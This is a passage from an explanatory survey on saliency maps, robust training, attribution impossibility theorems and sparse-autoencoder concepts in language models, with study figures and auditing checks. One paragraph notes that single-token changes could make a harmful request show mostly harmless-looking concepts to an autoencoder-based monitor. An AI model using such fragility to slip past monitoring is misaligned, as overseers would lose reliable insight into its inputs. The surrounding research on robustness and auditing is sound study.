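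*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* includes a study of how people see saliency maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision input-gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each picture had one map from a standard network, one from a robust network and one from a robust network with smoothed feature maps. Without knowing which was which, the students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they chose the most comprehensible of the three.

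| | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (average rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (average rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

These figures measure perceived sufficiency and trust, not faithfulness. On the ROAD test of faithfulness, the three networks' gradient maps scored very similarly for these datasets. The students trusted the robust networks' classifications more, although these networks were less accurate on ordinary images.

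### Training for clear gradients

Robust training usually makes gradients clearer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether the connection also runs the other way. They trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients, without using any perturbed images, and then measured how robust the networks were. Their objective adds a second term to the usual loss:

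$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_t \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla S_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x,t)$ is the desired direction for the gradient of class $t$'s logit. The term in square brackets is zero when the gradient points exactly in that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The simplest targets point from the image towards a picture $r_t$ that represents the class, so $g(x,t) = r_t - x$. In one version, $r_t$ was an arbitrary training image. More elaborate targets came from a diffusion model and approximated the gradient of an ideal classifier. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

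| Training | Ordinary images | Attack of Euclidean length 0.5 | Attack of 8/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients aimed at one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients aimed at diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

With a vision transformer, the diffusion targets raised accuracy from 0.9 to 61.0 per cent under the Euclidean attack and from 80.5 to 85.8 per cent on ordinary images. Giving the second term more weight made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust.

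Earlier experiments had made models robust and found clearer gradients. Ganz and colleagues changed the gradients directly, so their results show that training for aligned gradients can cause robustness. It's less certain that the gradients help because they resemble an object. When the image changes slightly, the target $r_t - x$ changes by the same small amount. The objective therefore also rewards gradients whose direction changes slowly across images, and steadier gradients could make a model more robust whatever they look like. Training towards equally steady but meaningless targets, such as one noise pattern per class, would help separate the two explanations.

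A clear map does not prove that a model is robust. Adding the same term to every logit can change a logit's map without changing any predicted label. The targets in this experiment differ between classes, though, so no single shared term could satisfy them all. Aggarwal and colleagues' network with the smallest training budget also had clear gradients but little resistance to a strong attack. Attacking a model and counting its errors tests its robustness directly.

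### Robust models in medical imaging

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 photographs to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of benign skin lesion. Judged by eye, the robust networks' maps were sharper than the standard network's and mostly stayed on the lesion. For some melanomas, they highlighted the colour variation typical of the disease. But for other images that the robust networks classified correctly, the maps highlighted hairs or dark areas of the picture, or looked like noise.

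The maps also depended on details of the training. Networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training images, produced noticeably different maps for the same lesion, as did networks with different training budgets. For one photograph, the map from a network trained with a small budget mainly highlighted hairs, while maps from larger budgets highlighted the lesion. The clearest maps tended to come from budgets between 3 and 5 in Euclidean length, and budgets of 8 or more made the maps very noisy.

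The differences between seeds that Margeloiu and colleagues interpret as a weakness of saliency methods may instead reflect differences between the networks, because equally accurate networks trained from different seeds can rely on different features. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, one network may use the first and another the second, and faithful maps of the two networks would then have to differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a similar general result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

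The maps that highlight hairs may also be accurate. Hairs are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but a network can still use them, and if it does, the unattractive map reveals a fault that a doctor would want to know about. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best training budget, the one that gives the clearest explanation. Choosing a network for each image this way would favour plausibility over faithfulness.

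In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) compared maps with experts' annotations. They trained a new last layer for each of six networks pretrained on ImageNet, five robust and one standard, to detect broken bones in X-rays. On 69 X-rays, orthopaedic surgeons marked the points they considered critical for the diagnosis. The last two columns of the table show how many of the marked points fell among the brightest pixels of the input-gradient map.

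| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points in the brightest 5% | Points in the brightest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (robust) | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Swin (robust) | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 59.1% |
| NIG (robust) | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Revisiting (robust) | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| Light (robust) | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 40.5% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0% | 10.4% | 25.8% |

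The robust networks' maps all matched the surgeons' marks better than the standard network's map did, though not in strict order of robustness. With integrated gradients, the standard network's map covered only 3.6 and 10.6 per cent of the points, whereas a random map would cover 5 and 15 per cent on average. Robustness may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also had different architectures and the standard one was the least accurate even on unperturbed X-rays.

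How closely a saliency map matches surgeons' marks measures its plausibility. Suppose a network detected fractures by looking for plaster casts. A faithful map would highlight the cast and miss the surgeons' marks, while a map that matched the marks would hide the network's reliance on casts.

A retrained network's map explains only that network. If a hospital retrains its fracture detector for robustness and gets a map that follows the break, the original detector may still have relied on a cast. To rely on the new map, the hospital has to make its predictions with the robust network too, and accept any loss of accuracy.

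### What attribution scores cannot show

Some common inferences fail even when the map and the prediction come from the same model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) studies questions about what a model would do if a feature changed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would improve the result, and an auditor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

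Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are linear as well as complete, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also relies on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as an all-black image usually does. The set of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and differently further away, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both.

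Suppose a lender's model has a single feature, income, and gives an output of 10 for an applicant with an income of 50,000 and 4 for the baseline income of zero. Complete attribution scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so the score for income is $10 - 4 = 6$. The score is 6 whether the output is still rising at 50,000 or peaked at an income of 40,000 and is now falling, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a higher income would help. If the output at zero income were 14 instead of 4, the score would be $-4$, even though the model's outputs for incomes near 50,000 would be the same.

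It follows that no rule based only on the score can guarantee a better answer than guessing. For any such rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Here specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the correct answer is "no", and sensitivity is the same for "yes". Tossing a coin gives one half for each, which already reaches the limit. So without further knowledge of the model, a positive score doesn't justify concluding that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't justify concluding that the model ignores the feature.

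This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that such conclusions are usually wrong. But for one family of simple models with a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the score and the gradient have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were close to chance. The image tests were demanding because they concerned single pixels, whereas most people use a saliency map to find regions, but the theorem also covers groups of features.

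The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which doesn't depend on a distant baseline. The gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, but how small the change must be depends on the model's curvature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a response. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, this approach is better for testing a specific suspicion than for searching the whole image.

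### Concepts inside language models

Attribution maps describe a model's inputs, but researchers also explain models through their internal activations. One way is to label each entry in a sparse autoencoder's learned list with the concept it seems to represent. If $h$ is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \phi(Wh + b)$$

where $\phi$ sets most of the values to zero. The concepts whose values remain above zero are active, and they form the explanation. As with saliency maps, a small change to the input can alter the explanation, and either the tool or the model could be responsible.

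Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added one token (a word or part of a word) in short texts and compared which concepts were active in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models before and after. With a token chosen to disrupt the explanation, only about 20 to 30 per cent of the original concepts stayed active. Other attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the concepts of an unrelated text. Even replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap with the original concepts to between 66 and 73 per cent, although it never switched any of the individually tracked concepts on or off.

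Li and colleagues trained linear probes to check whether the language model itself had changed. Each probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to detect one property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attacks, the probes failed to detect their properties at most 4.5 percentage points more often. They conclude that the explanations are fragile even when the language model remains stable.

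Like an unchanged label from an image classifier, however, the probes are limited evidence of stability. Each probe tracks one broad property, so the activations may have moved a long way in other directions, and the study did not use the distance between them as its test. A single token can also change what a text means, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe", and a faithful explanation should then change too. The result still matters for anyone who uses these concepts to monitor a language model, because an attacker could make a harmful request produce mostly harmless-looking concepts, while a simple probe would still detect the harm.

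*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it kept the language model, GPT-2, the same and varied only the autoencoder. The autoencoders keep only the $k$ concepts with the highest values, so a tiny shift in those values can replace one concept with another. For example, if $k$ is 1 and two concepts have values of 0.51 and 0.50, lowering the first or raising the second by 0.02 changes which concept is kept.

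They measured how often a concept active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase. For rare concepts, those active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time, the average fell from 64.5 per cent with $k = 32$ to 49.7 per cent with $k = 128$. In the largest autoencoder, concepts closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1 per cent of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6 per cent. Every autoencoder described the same language model, so the differences between settings must come from the method. A larger $k$ also approximated the activations more accurately, so a better fit came with less stable explanations.

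Changing the training objective made rare concepts 8.8 percentage points more likely to survive a paraphrase. Some of the concepts that still disappear may do so correctly, because a rare concept can represent a particular wording that the paraphrase removes.

Comparisons with human judgement are harder to interpret. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns and examined which concepts were active at the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but adding an adjective removed some of the concepts that were active for "shovel", a larger change than people's sense of the meaning would suggest. This makes the explanation less plausible but doesn't show that it is unfaithful, because the language model may represent "shovel" and "yellow shovel" quite differently. Bolik and colleagues also found that overlap between active concepts followed the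 model's own similarities between words more closely than people's.

Training a new autoencoder on the same language model can also change the list of concepts. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show theoretically in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such changes are likely, and propose a more stable design. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), concepts that reappear across runs are easier to interpret, while the others more often respond to punctuation or word fragments.

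Differences between runs don't necessarily mean that either list is wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that the model may represent a concept as a curved surface, which an autoencoder can divide in many equally valid ways. For example, one run might divide the day at each hour and another at each half-hour. Both would be accurate, but an auditor would be wrong to treat either set of divisions as the model's own.

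### Checks that separate the causes

In the earlier example, the saliency maps for two nearly identical pneumonia scans highlight opposite lungs. An auditor with access to the network can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time.

The easiest check is to compare the logits as well as the labels. If the gap between the pneumonia logit and the next-highest logit has fallen from 4 to 0.5, the model has responded differently to the two images, and a faithful map might well change. If the gap is still 4, the check doesn't settle whether a faithful map should change, because a model can reach the same output in different ways.

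The auditor can then test the effect of finite changes to the highlighted regions by replacing each lung in turn with realistic healthy tissue, in both images, and recording how far the pneumonia logit's lead falls. The table shows two made-up results.

| Region replaced | Result A: first image | Result A: second image | Result B: first image | Result B: second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
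| Right lung | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

In result A, the prediction depends on the left lung in both images, so the second map is misleading about that dependence, even if it is an exact gradient. In result B, the model's dependence has moved with the map, so the map is right and the model is inconsistent. If replacing either lung alone has little effect, the auditor should replace both, because each may be enough for the prediction on its own. Several kinds of replacement are better than one, since signs of editing may affect the prediction.

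Tests like this examine causes more directly than most research on robust models does. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) notes that studies linking robustness to interpretability have measured sensitivity, attribution or the quality of representations, but not how the model's computation is causally organised.

A second attribution method is most useful if it works differently from the first. The input gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all use gradients, so they may share the same errors. Occlusion is more independent because it covers whole patches of the image. But on BlockMNIST, occlusion and the gradient methods all highlighted the uninformative block in standard models, so agreement between methods can't replace a direct test. Disagreement may come from a method's settings rather than the model. For example, Margeloiu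 and colleagues point out that integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the dark pixels of a melanoma almost no importance, because they barely differ from the baseline.

If a map looks the same after the auditor randomises the network's weights, it can't be evidence of what the network has learned.

Retraining takes the most compute of any check, and it produces new models. Training several networks with different random seeds shows whether the instability is peculiar to one network or typical of that kind of training. The auditor can also train a robust network and attack its maps, keeping the attribution method and perturbation size the same. If the maps are much steadier, the original network's function was part of the cause. If they are just as fragile, the method deserves more suspicion, although the robust training may have been too weak. With a sparse autoencoder, the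 auditor can retrain only the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged, so any change in the reported concepts must come from the autoencoder.
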